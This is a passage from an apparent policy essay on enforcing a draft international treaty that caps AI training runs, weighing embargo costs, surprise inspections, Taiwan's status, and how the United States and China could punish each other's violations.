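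States that imposed an embargo would also lose a great deal. Suppose stopping the violation is worth 40 to the United States and an embargo would work half the time, so that imposing one gains it 20 on average, before counting its own losses. If the embargo cut off memory that American companies cannot replace, and the United States lost 25 as a result, even it, the most committed state, would rather do nothing. With a stockpile and a second supplier, it might lose only 12, and it would impose the embargo. Spare supplies therefore matter more than any clause on sanctions. Governments could also punish only the company, as the US Congress did with Toshiba Machine, and would lose far less than from an embargo on the whole country.

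A great power may not want anyone to find out whether its ally broke the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors need the Council's unanimous agreement to make a surprise visit to a suspected site, so the United States could block a visit to a South Korean data centre. China could then act on its own evidence, and the United States might treat a Chinese attack on the data centre as an attack on an ally. If inspectors could make such visits unless both powers objected, China would have less reason to rely on its own spies.

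Taiwan is a harder case, because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities. But Article XII also covers actions against non-parties. If China accused a Taiwanese company of a forbidden run, it could call an attack on the island a Protective Action. The draft forbids using such actions as a pretext for taking territory, but China could veto a Council finding that it had done so. Taiwan's government and the United States would want much firmer protection before either accepted the treaty.

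### The United States or China

If one of the two leading powers trained above the ceiling, the Council could do nothing, because neither Article III nor Article XI requires an accused member to recuse itself. The draft instead has each power run its own verification and allows it to act on what it finds. The other power would therefore have to do most of the punishing.

The United States and China have limited peaceful options for punishing each other. The United States could cut Chinese banks off from dollars and stop selling China chips, but China is already trying to do without both. China could withhold rare earths, as it threatened to do in 2025. All of these measures would also hurt the country that imposed them. Either country could resume its own AI training, but it could not credibly threaten to do so if it believed the training was dangerous.

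Using force is even riskier, because even a small chance of nuclear war can outweigh any gain from an attack. Hacking might be safer, and mutual assured AI malfunction relies on each power's fear of sabotage by the other.

Most other states would stay out of the punishment, often with good reason. A country is not free riding if it would lose more by breaking with China than the whole group would gain from its participation. Punishment of a superpower may fail because the punishing states would lose more than they achieved, and penalizing countries that stay out would then do harm. Compensating those countries for joining would not help either, because the group would have to pay them more than it gained.

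The United States and China could also agree to raise the ceiling over everyone else's objections, because amendments under the draft take effect once the Council's members agree. The other parties could only withdraw, and they would have to give up their large clusters to do so.

The most important clause for enforcing the treaty against either power permanently stations the other's inspectors in its data centres. A million H100 chips could complete a run a thousand times above the ceiling in about eleven days, and an accused party has almost half that time, five days, to answer a complaint. Inspectors already at the site could report the run within hours. If the host expelled them, its rival could infer a violation without waiting five days for an answer.
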